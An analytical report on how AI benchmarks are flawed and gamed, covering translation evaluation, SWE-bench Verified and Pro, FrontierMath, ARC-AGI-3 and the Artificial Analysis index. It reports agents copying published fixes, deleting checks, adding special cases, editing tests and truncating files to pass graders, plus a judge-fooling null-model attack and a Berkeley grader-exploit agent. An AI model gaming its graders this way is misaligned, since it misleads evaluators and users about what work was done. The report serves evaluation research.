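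The official evaluation used professional annotators (*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, 2025). Even language-model judges cannot completely replace them. Lavie and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, report that large language models did well at ranking whole systems, while older reference-based metrics were better at scoring individual passages. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a Cohere translation model, cites Lavie and colleagues for the broader claim that metrics such as XCOMET and MetricX no longer correlate well with human evaluation, and uses GPT-5.6 Sol as its judge instead.

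Developers are already optimising for judges of this kind. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that generates a pool of translations, has language models compare them in pairs, and submits the one with the most votes. In the team's own offline evaluation on the 2025 test, this clearly beat scoring each candidate separately. The method may well improve translations, but it also makes a ranking by similar judges less trustworthy.

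### The limits of human judgement

Human ratings work as a held-out measure at WMT because entrants cannot consult the raters while choosing their translations. But the raters do not judge every entry. In 2024 the organisers used AutoRank, an automatic ranking based on metrics, to decide which systems people would judge, so a developer who ignored the metrics risked elimination before anyone read the translations. In 2025, 36 teams entered, but the budget covered human evaluation of about 18 systems per language pair, and the automatic ranking was the official result for the rest.

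The main reason is the cost of human ratings. In the 2024 contest, people gave about 57,000 passage ratings across nine language pairs. At an average of 22 seconds each, that is roughly 350 hours of work, not counting preparation. The organisers need bilingual raters, preferably professional translators, because the errors that remain in machine translations are often hard to spot.

The ratings are also noisy. Most scores in 2024 were close to 100, leaving little room to separate good systems. To catch careless raters, the organisers replaced parts of some translations with random text and checked that the scores fell, which they did for 96% of the damaged passages. This is reassuring, but random text is much easier to notice than a slightly wrong legal term.

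Raters may also prefer a certain style or apply different standards. For English to Hindi, they ranked the professional human translation below at least five machine systems. The organisers concluded that the human translation was poor. An automatic check had also given it a low score, but the agency that supplied it had insisted it was flawless. The raters may instead have liked the smoothness of machine output, and the scores alone cannot show which explanation is right.

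For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to have people judge every system, except perhaps obvious outliers, instead of using metrics to eliminate the weaker ones. Raters would compare translations directly, and according to WMT's page for a related task, weaker systems would gradually receive fewer ratings. This would remove most of the advantage of optimising a metric to reach the human round. However, the scores of weaker systems would be less certain, and a good system with a few unlucky early ratings could stay ranked too low unless the sampling allows for that.

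## Passing the grader without doing the task: coding and agent benchmarks

WMT can use human raters to correct its automatic rankings, but most coding and agent benchmarks have only an automatic grader. If the grader accepts something other than a solution, a system can rise on the leaderboard without doing the task.

### How automatic graders work

Coding benchmarks usually grade with unit tests, short programs that run a piece of software and compare the result with the correct one. Each SWE-bench task has two sets of tests, both hidden from the system. One set fails on the original code and should pass once the system has fixed the fault. The other passes on the original code and should still pass afterward, so it catches fixes that break something else.

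Agents take many steps on a website, server or desktop computer, but graders often check only the final state. In CVE-Bench, for example, agents attack software with a known security flaw, and the grader checks whether the attack's intended effect has appeared on the target server.

Open-ended requests have no single correct result, so some benchmarks use a language model as the judge. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a version of GPT-4 compares a system's answers to 805 requests with those of a reference model. The system's win rate is roughly the share of comparisons it wins.

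In a late 2025 post, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) distinguishes two ways of beating such graders. In solution contamination, an agent finds information during the test that it would not have in real work, such as someone else's fix. In grader gaming, an agent submits something that scores well but does not accomplish the task.

Graders can also reject correct work. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* describes a web task whose grader marked correct actions as wrong because it looked for a page element that the website had since removed.

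### An answer that ignores the question

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues built a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant answer to every request. On AlpacaEval 2.0, its length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers, was 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model at the time. Without the adjustment, the null model had 76.9% and the verified model 51.3%.

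The researchers first tried answers that only praised themselves, which won less than 1% of comparisons. The successful answer imitated the layout of the form in which the judge received the two answers, so the judge treated part of the answer as part of the form. This alone gave a length-controlled win rate of 76.8%. The rest of the final win rate came from adding text in front of the answer, which the researchers found by automated search.

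The usual safeguards would not have caught the null model. Its lead in the unadjusted win rate was more than ten standard errors, so it would pass any significance test. Keeping the test requests secret would not have helped, because the researchers tuned the answer on ten requests from a different, public collection. The length adjustment even raised the null model's score, because its answer was short. A person reading a few of the answers would have noticed the problem immediately.

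Zheng and colleagues present this as a proof of concept and do not claim that a ranked model did it. Their judge dates from November 2023, so the result is weak evidence of how easily someone could fool a current one. Developers and organisers, including WMT's, have continued to use model judges since then.

### SWE-bench Verified and its faulty tests

OpenAI helped to create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because the original SWE-bench contained vague problem reports and tests that rejected correct fixes. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and 500 passed. SWE-bench's organisers describe these tasks as solvable, with clear descriptions and correct tests.

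Even when a benchmark's tasks are sound, a model can pass without solving them if it has access to the answers. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model that beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. Its test environment contained the projects' complete history, including changes made after the problem report, and the model read existing solutions there.

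IQuest-Coder's developers first announced a score of 81.4%, then corrected it to 76.2%, a difference of 26 tasks, after removing access to the later history. Without the leak, the model kept most of its score but lost its lead over larger rival models.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

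In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required details of the code that the problem report did not mention. One report asked for a change to a program that draws diagrams of software, so that it would take account of type annotations. The tests used a function called get_annotation, so a correct fix that named the function differently would fail. In 26 other tasks, the tests checked features that the report did not describe. One of these tasks came from a change that fixed three faults, and the tests covered all three, although the report described only one. The remaining seven tasks had other problems.

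The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, which are more likely to be faulty than the rest. The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the full benchmark, which is probably a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks.

OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to find out what they had memorized about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem report for some tasks. Google's model, given only a task's identifier, produced details of the fix, including line numbers. OpenAI concluded that improvements on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it during training, and stopped reporting scores on it.

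### Does a very high score point to recall?

These findings suggest that if the tests reject correct solutions, a system that passes them must have memorized what they require. If no correct solution could pass the tests for the 82 flawed tasks, a system that had not memorized their requirements could pass at most 418 of the 500 tasks, or 83.6%.

The best score OpenAI cited in February was 80.9%, below this limit. The two leaders in the snapshot used earlier for the winner's curse had each solved 396 tasks. They could have done this by solving none of the flawed tasks and 95% of the other 418, so their scores alone are not evidence of recall.

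A score of 95% would be more suspicious, because it would require passing at least 57 of the flawed tasks. But a system could pass some of them fairly, since OpenAI described them as extremely difficult or impossible, rather than all impossible. For example, a developer familiar with the project might well choose the name get_annotation. If a correct fix had a 20% chance of passing each flawed test, a system would pass about 16 of the 82, and passing 57 would be almost impossible without outside information. If the chance were 70%, a system would be expected to pass about 57. How suspicious the score is therefore depends on how strict the flawed tests are, which the number of flawed tasks does not show.

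The content of a model's solutions is better evidence of recall than its score. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, needed a parameter called edit_only, which the problem report did not explicitly require. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had introduced this parameter around version 4.1. This is strong evidence of recall on that task, but it does not establish how the model solved the other 30.

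A very high score on flawed tests suggests that a system had information from outside the task. It could have remembered it from training, found it during the evaluation or guessed it from the project's conventions. Incomplete solutions could also have passed because the tests were weak.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of support for SWE-bench Pro

In February OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from Scale AI with longer tasks from more varied projects. Its public part has 731 tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

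The audit began with an automatic filter that flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, labelling 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 (34.1%) broken.

If no system could pass a broken task, the best possible score would be 72.6% by the lower count of broken tasks and 65.9% by the higher one. A pass rate of 80.3% is well above both limits. But some broken tasks are easier to pass because their tests are too weak, which was the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark, according to the engineers. Leaving those tasks out of the higher count raises the limit to 75.4%, so the model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least 36 tasks with overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions.

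OpenAI's earlier probing found some contamination on SWE-bench Pro, but no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. This makes memorization a less likely explanation here than on SWE-bench Verified. There is much better evidence that models looked up the fixes during the test.

OpenAI did the audit itself, and its models compete on the benchmark. It also withdrew its recommendation only five months after making it, which is a reason for caution about its judgement of benchmarks, whether it recommends or criticises them. But the benchmark's maker has since found widespread faults too, as described below.

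### Looking up the fix

The clearest measurements of what happens when agents lose internet access come from Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool and sells its own model, Composer. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain had an AI auditor read the records of 731 attempts by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The auditor judged that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful attempts. Most of these fixes came from the public web, and others came from the project history supplied with the task.

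Cursor then removed the history and blocked the internet, except for downloads of required software components. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 dropped from 87.1% to 73.0% at its highest effort setting, and Composer 2.5 from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 point.

Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of Opus 4.8's score, but it lost only 14 points when it could no longer retrieve them. The model could apparently have solved roughly three quarters of those tasks anyway.

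Closing these channels also changed the order of the models. Jain lists results for 18 combinations of model and effort setting on SWE-bench Multilingual. Six of them show the pattern:

| Model | Standard score (%) | Restricted score (%) | Standard rank | Restricted rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16 | 82.03 | 1 | 1 |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80 | 80.47 | 3 | 3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15 | 71.60 | 9 | 18 |
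| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00 | 75.20 | 10 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80 | 74.40 | 11 | 13 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33 | 76.06 | 15 | 8 |

Cursor has a commercial interest in how coding models compare, but its own model fell furthest in this table, which makes the result more believable. The drops may slightly overstate the effect of copying, because agents also lost access to ordinary documentation. The drops also depend on the prompt. Jain reports more attempts to exploit the test when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. The project histories came from old copies of the benchmark, and the organisers have since removed later changes from the histories in newer copies.

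Some evaluators had already taken these precautions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of new models, describes such a set-up in *SWE-bench Verified*, with no network access and no project history from after the problem report.

Blocking access to published fixes makes sense if a benchmark is meant to measure whether a system can work out a fix itself. A programmer would sensibly use a published fix, but most faults that a company wants fixed don't have one, so a score that includes copied fixes overstates how well a system would handle those faults.

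### Full marks without solving a task

A team at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent solely to exploit graders. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that it scored 100% or nearly 100% on six widely used agent benchmarks without solving a single task. It also scored about 98% on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests desktop computer use.

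The team attributes these results mainly to poor isolation. An agent needs to run programs and change files, and many benchmarks let it do so in the same environment that later produces or stores its grade. The agent may then be able to influence its grade without doing the task.

The audit, published in April 2026, shows that these scores were possible, but not that any ranked system obtained its score this way. The weaknesses are a problem even if nobody has exploited them. To find out whether ranked systems used them, someone has to read the records of their attempts or regrade their work in a clean environment.

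CAISI used an AI tool to search the records of its own evaluations of models from 2025 and earlier for cheating, and people confirmed the cases that succeeded. Of 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o3 solved two by using a newer version of the code. OpenAI's o4-mini passed five by removing checks or adding special cases that would not work as real fixes. CAISI found no successful cheating by the other models it examined, but it warns that its tool may have missed some cases.

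The problem was more common on CVE-Bench, where several models produced the effect the grader checked for without using the intended security flaw. In one task, the agent was supposed to make a server unresponsive by exploiting a specific flaw, but GPT-4o overloaded the server instead.

Failed attempts were more common than successful ones. All the models in CAISI's tests tried to guess the answer to at least one challenge on Cybench, another security benchmark, but none succeeded. Several edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, which had no effect because the grader restores them before running the tests.

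CAISI's low counts are compatible with Cursor's much higher ones, because CAISI tested older models and used different tests and prompts. The rate varies widely even for recent models. When Scale AI ran the newer Opus 5 with internet access on a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro, only 5% of its attempts contacted websites that host code. A rate measured for one model in one set-up is therefore a poor guide to the rate for a different model or set-up.

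### Passing with incomplete work

A grader can also give too much credit when a system makes an honest attempt. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, examined 4,487 attempts by recent models that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks. Their method works as follows:

1. An AI agent splits the task description into separate requirements and notes which ones the existing tests cover.
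2. It looks for requirements that the submitted code may violate and writes a new test for each.
3. It runs the new test on the benchmark's reference solution and keeps the test only if that solution passes.
4. If the submitted code fails the test, a second agent checks whether the test covers something the task description requires. Only then does the attempt count as wrong.

By this standard, 34.4% of the successful attempts violated at least one requirement, which lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. The results varied widely between benchmarks:

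| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Found to violate a requirement (%) | Original success rate (%) | Corrected success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6 | 80.5 | 74.4 |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2 | 64.7 | 52.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2 | 51.4 | 36.4 |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5 | 45.7 | 25.8 |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6 | 35.4 | 16.5 |

Nearly two thirds of the passing attempts came from DeepSWE, so it largely determines the overall figure. Its result is surprising because engineers wrote its tasks and tests from scratch, partly to avoid the weak tests that other benchmarks had taken from existing projects.

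Not all of these attempts gamed the grader. One clear case of gaming was in a DeepSWE task where an agent had to produce a compressed file smaller than another. The tests compared only the sizes, and the agent cut off the end of a valid file, which made it smaller but unreadable. In another task, the code handled ordinary lists correctly but failed when a program assigned a list to itself in reverse order, which looks like a normal mistake that the tests missed.

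The 34.4% figure is an estimate of how often the tests accepted incomplete or incorrect work, and only part of that involves cheating. With or without cheating, such passes make the score overstate how much finished work the system delivers to a buyer.

The estimate also depends on how strictly one reads the task descriptions. Yao and colleagues tried a version of their method that saves work by reusing each new test on other attempts at the same task. On three of the benchmarks, this version rejected 64% of the passing attempts, compared with 43% for the full method, and the full method also rejected only about half of the attempts that this version did. The researchers attribute the disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions. Since the two versions differ this much, the corrected scores are rough estimates.

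The corrections are also one-sided, because Yao and colleagues examined only attempts that had passed. Attempts that faulty tests had wrongly rejected still counted as failures. OpenAI found many such tests in SWE-bench Verified, so the corrected 74.4% on that benchmark may understate how often the model solved the problem.

### Repairing SWE-bench Pro

In October 2026, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, published a repaired version of the benchmark. The team came from Scale AI, which made the original, and the AI company Reflection AI. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and dropped 89, so 66% needed a repair or removal. They counted each task once, under its main flaw:

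| Flaw | Usual effect | Tasks repaired | Tasks dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests check something the instructions don't mention | Rejects correct solutions | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | Rejects correct solutions | 10 | 5 |
| Fault in the grading software or test environment | Rejects correct solutions | 228 | 19 |
| Tests are too weak | Accepts incomplete solutions | 1 | 33 |
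| Instructions give away the solution | Makes the task easier | 18 | 4 |
| Miscellaneous | Varies | 15 | 6 |

The 66% cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's estimate of 30%, because many of the repairs were minor. On 223 tasks, for instance, the team changed only the files that control the grading. Their work still supports OpenAI's main finding, and Scale AI had little reason to exaggerate the faults in its own benchmark.

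Whenever someone changed a task's instructions to correct a flaw, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution wrote a fix from the new instructions. The team kept the change only if this fix passed the hidden tests. This is a good check that the instructions contain enough information, but it cannot show that the tests are thorough, because a correct fix would also pass weak tests.

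The new version also blocks the ways agents had found or faked solutions. During an attempt, an agent can connect only to the model that runs it. The grader then applies the agent's changes to a fresh copy of the project, so anything the agent altered elsewhere has no effect. Some agents that could not download a missing software component made a fake one outside their submitted changes, so their work passed in the original environment but failed in the fresh copy. These were real attempts by ranked models, but they affected only a handful of the 642 remaining tasks.

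Copying had been much more common before the team blocked the network. One leading model had copied the published solution word for word on 351 tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, it passed only 237 of those tasks. The 114 lost tasks equal 15.6 points on the original benchmark, close to the 14.1 points Cursor measured for Opus 4.8.

Despite these restrictions, the best scores rose. Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks in the new version, failing only four, and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 99.1%. Many of the failures on the original benchmark had therefore come from faulty tasks. None of the five systems had solved one of these tasks, but all five did once its instructions said that the program should drop ".app" from application names.

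A score of 99.4% doesn't prove that Opus 5 did everything the tasks required. The engineers dropped tasks with weak tests when they found them, but with one exception they did not strengthen any tests. Yao and colleagues had found passing attempts that violated requirements on at least 110 tasks of the original benchmark. Even if all 89 dropped tasks were among them, at least 21 would remain in the new version. The audits by OpenAI and Scale AI relied partly on failed attempts, which help identify tests that are too strict, but many weak tests can be found only by examining successful attempts closely.

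The two leaders are also only two tasks apart, far too few to rank them. The team therefore made a harder set from the 51 tasks that at least two of five model families had failed. Opus 5 scored 98.0% on this set and Fable 5.1 scored 92.2%, a difference of three tasks. Some of the failures used to select the tasks were probably bad luck, so the set may be somewhat easier than it looks. It clearly separates weaker systems, with scores as low as 52.9%, but the researchers acknowledge that it cannot rank the top four.

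### The harness as part of the score

A model's score can also depend on its harness. The Decoder reports that Epoch AI ran models in several harnesses on SWE-bench Verified and found differences of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. These are much larger than the 0.9 points by which luck inflated the leaders' scores on the same benchmark. A better harness helps people who use it, but it does not improve the model itself.

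Dan and colleagues found smaller differences with newer models. They ran three models in three harnesses on all 642 tasks of the repaired benchmark. The best and worst harnesses were 0.9 points apart for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The differences were smaller partly because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored at least 95% in every harness, which left little room for variation. The choice of harness could still affect cost, since Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another.

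Developers often choose the harness for their own model and take their rivals' scores from elsewhere. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) compared the tables that four companies published with new models in early September 2026. Opus 5 scored 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0 in Anthropic's table and 68.3% in Meta's. Google's table also listed 75.4%, but Google had copied the figure from Anthropic, so it was not independent confirmation.

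The gap was wider on AutomationBench, where Anthropic reported 26.9% for Opus 5 and Meta reported 50.3%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic reported 19.6% and Meta 46.7%. Opus 5 was ahead in both tables, but taking one model's score from Anthropic and the other's from Meta could put Opus 5 ahead by about 31 points or GPT-5.6 Sol ahead by about 20. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed even more between two harnesses, as the next section describes.

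SWE-bench's organisers offer a partial solution. Their full leaderboard accepts any combination of model and harness, but a separate "Bash Only" table is meant to compare the models themselves by running them all in the same harness. This stops developers from gaining an advantage by tuning the harness, although the common harness may still suit some models better than others. Inkling, for example, scored 91.6% in its best harness and 84.1% in its worst, so the choice of a common harness would affect its rank.

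## Keeping the test secret: ARC-AGI-3, FrontierMath and the Artificial Analysis index

If developers never see a benchmark's tasks, they can't train on them or look up the answers. But the organiser has to send the tasks to the model to test it, and the leading commercial models run only on servers that their developers or partner companies control. Most secret tests are therefore only partly secret, because the developer may receive every question the organiser asks.

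Three organisations have handled test secrecy differently. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The company Artificial Analysis combines nine tests, some secret and some public, into its Intelligence Index.

| | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private games | FrontierMath | Intelligence Index v5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the items | ARC Prize | Epoch AI, with OpenAI holding a large share | Artificial Analysis and the tests' makers |
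| Who runs the model | ARC Prize | Usually Epoch AI | Artificial Analysis |
| What developers learn | Scores and costs at each setting | Scores | Scores on each of the nine tests |
| What can still leak | The games and the winning moves | OpenAI's copy, and the questions in each run | The questions, and the answers sent to models that act as graders |

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, so a player has to work out what the controls do and how to win. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with humans. To set the human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

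ARC Prize divides the games into three sets. Anyone can play the public games, so a high score on them could come from practice. The private games are for a Kaggle competition, in which entrants submit their whole system to be run offline, so they learn little beyond a score. Commercial developers rarely submit their models this way, so ARC Prize tests them on the semi-private games, which are unpublished but have to pass through the developer's servers. A developer could save these exchanges, including the winning moves from any game its model won, and ARC Prize has to trust the developer not to train on them.

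In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games in two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness (%) | Score, Provider Adapter harness (%) | Cost, Standard harness ($ thousand) | Cost, Provider Adapter harness ($ thousand) |
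|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26 | 17 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37 | 18 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 41 | 19 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48 | 19 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38 | 21 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 50 | 23 |

The harnesses differ in what information they keep between requests. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. Memory mattered more than reasoning effort for Astra, which scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

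ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. To score well, a model must work out a game and write notes good enough for it to continue from. The Provider Adapter measures a model together with the memory features its developer built for it, which is closer to what a customer can buy. Both results are valid, but a ranking should not mix them.

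Many reports mixed scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's own launch coverage had also printed this comparison. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, so the comparison made a gain of about 55 points look like 92.

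Before Astra's release, OpenAI had argued for different test conditions. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published on 29 July, describes OpenAI's own harness with the same two features, retained reasoning and condensed conversations. The argument was reasonable, since customers can use these features. But a developer that influences the test conditions has an advantage unless its rivals' models get equivalent treatment. ARC Prize now plans to report clearly labelled results from both harnesses.

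The results give some evidence against simple memorisation. A model that had memorised the winning moves would hardly need notes, yet Astra scored only 17.5% at low effort in the Standard harness. The results don't show how much OpenAI had trained Astra on similar games. A secret test can't detect that kind of training, just as GSM1k could not detect practice on school mathematics.

The semi-private set is now of little use for comparing the best models when each runs in its own developer's harness. The twelve results above also required running through the games at least twelve times on OpenAI's servers, and half of those runs had near-perfect scores.

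### FrontierMath's sponsor

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished problems that mathematicians had written for it. The following month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI did not disclose until around then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

It did not explain what OpenAI had received in return. That became controversial in January 2025, after an online post called *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* drew attention to the arrangement. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to all the problems and solutions, except for a planned holdout set of 50 problems whose solutions it would not receive.

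Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly as the sponsor. The contract did allow Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for their work, but many of them didn't know. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that the organization should have pushed harder for openness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

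Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Outsiders had no way to check this. Even without training on the problems, a developer could use them to choose among versions of a model.

The holdout set was meant to let Epoch AI test models on problems whose solutions no developer had. It isn't completely secure, because OpenAI owns the statements and could pay mathematicians to solve them. Epoch AI later added a harder group of problems, called Tier 4, and withheld both the statements and solutions of 20 of them.

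### Scores on seen and unseen problems

By early 2026, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 unpublished problems in Tiers 1–3 and to 28 of the 48 in Tier 4. If this had helped its models, they should have done better on those problems than on the held-out ones. Epoch AI reported the figures for three of them, in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*:

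| Model | Problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

Only the last row shows a gap in the direction that leaked solutions would produce, and chance alone would cause a gap that large nearly one time in five. On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen. GPT-5.2 Pro's gap is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.03), but GPT-5.4 Pro's is not (p ≈ 0.07). The models are related and attempted the same problems, so the repeated pattern is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

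The held-out Tier 4 problems are probably easier, which could hide a benefit from access by raising the held-out score. Running other developers' models on both groups would help, because those developers had none of the solutions. If their models showed the same gap, difficulty would be the likely cause.

The held-out groups are also small. In Tiers 1–3, the standard error of the difference is about 7.6 points, so leaked solutions would have to add about 21 points, or about 40 on Tier 4, to have an 80% chance of producing a significant result. The figures show no sign that OpenAI benefited greatly from its access, but they are too imprecise to detect a gain of 5 or 10 points.

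### Errors in 42% of the problems

On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 147 of the original 350 problems (42%). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 123 corrected and five removed problems in Tiers 1–3, and 12 corrected and seven removed in Tier 4. Some of the problems had been in use for about 19 months.

Scores from before and after the correction are not directly comparable. In 2025, when 127 runs by various models had together solved 57% of the problems, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated that further attempts would not bring the total above 70%. Faulty problems may partly explain that limit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4. Some of the improvement since 2025 could have come from the repairs, since Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the original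 50 problems in that tier.

Secrecy makes errors in a test harder to find. If Epoch AI rejected a correct answer from a Google or Anthropic model because its own solution to a FrontierMath problem was wrong, the developer couldn't compare the two and complain, though OpenAI could, at least for the problems whose solutions it had. SWE-bench's tasks and tests were published, which allowed OpenAI and other outsiders to audit them.

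Still, publication doesn't ensure that a test is sound. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, cites a review that found invalid questions in several widely used benchmarks. The share ranged from 2% in the mathematics part of MMLU to 42% in GSM8K. GSM8K has been public for years, and the best models scored so high on it that they must have given the expected answer even to most of the questions the review considered invalid.

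The old errors in FrontierMath could also help detect leaks. If a model reproduced an unusual wrong answer from Epoch AI's original solutions, it had probably seen them. Epoch AI could look for such matches in its records of earlier runs.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis has increased the share of its index score that comes from private tests. Version 4.2, announced in September 2026, doubled that share to 40%, which Artificial Analysis (2026) said would make the evaluations harder for AI laboratories to game. Version 4.3 raised it to 45%, and version 5 followed on 28 October.

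ITHome reported that tests with private questions or hidden answers now make up 60% of the score. This is a share of the weight, not of the number of tests. The company's own record, published by Artificial Analysis, lists nine tests, of which the following five account for the 60%:

- AA-Briefcase, long office projects (15%)
- FrontierCode 2.0, changes to real software projects (15%)
- AA-Omniscience, factual questions (15%)
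- CritPt v2, physics problems (10%)
- AutomationBench-AA, tasks across several business programs (5%)

Artificial Analysis runs the models itself, so developers cannot choose a favourable harness or report only their best run. It also cuts off internet access during AA-Briefcase, and any FrontierCode attempt scores zero if a scanner flags it for looking up the solution.

Grading could also leak the test. AA-Briefcase uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as judges, and each judge receives the task's instructions and one of the criteria for passing it. AA-Omniscience uses an OpenAI model to compare each response with the correct answer. So when Artificial Analysis tests a company's model, it may also be sending secret material to two or three of that company's competitors. Whether those companies can keep it depends on their terms of service. A judge running on the organiser's own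 computers would avoid the problem, though it might grade less accurately.

### What the new ranking shows about gaming

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 in the new version, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. ITHome lists Kimi as the best open-weight model, meaning one that people can download, although Moonshot had not yet released it. The best open-weight model trailed the overall leader by 3 points in version 4.3 and by 12 in the new version. According to ITHome, the gap widened because the private tests removed points that models had gained by optimising for public questions.

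That may be partly true, but the tasks also changed. Artificial Analysis removed four tests worth 35% of the score and halved the weight of a fifth. It gave the freed 40% to FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, a revised version of the question set Humanity's Last Exam. It also revised the physics and factual questions. A model weak at scientific work would fall in this ranking even if its developer had never tuned it to a benchmark.

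The largest gaps ITHome mentions are also on public tests. On HLE-Diamond, Kimi scored 37% and Opus 5.5 scored 68%, which accounts for about 3 of the 12 points. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Kimi scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. Anyone can download both tests, so secrecy does not explain these gaps, although developers had little time to prepare for either test.

Kimi scored 25.5% on FrontierCode, which counts as private, almost the same as Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7%. It came first on the public Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67%. Qin and colleagues found possible signs that Kimi knew some of that test's hidden requirements, so its lead there deserves some suspicion. But a high score on one test and a low score on another do not establish that either score is inflated.

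Comparing scores on public and secret questions from the same test would give much better evidence. Artificial Analysis could do this with AA-Omniscience, which has a published sample as well as secret questions. If Kimi did better on the sample and other models of similar ability did not, gaming or contamination would be a likely cause. The company would need to choose the sample at random, or check that it was as difficult as the secret questions, to avoid the uncertainty that affects FrontierMath's holdout.

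### How a secret test wears out

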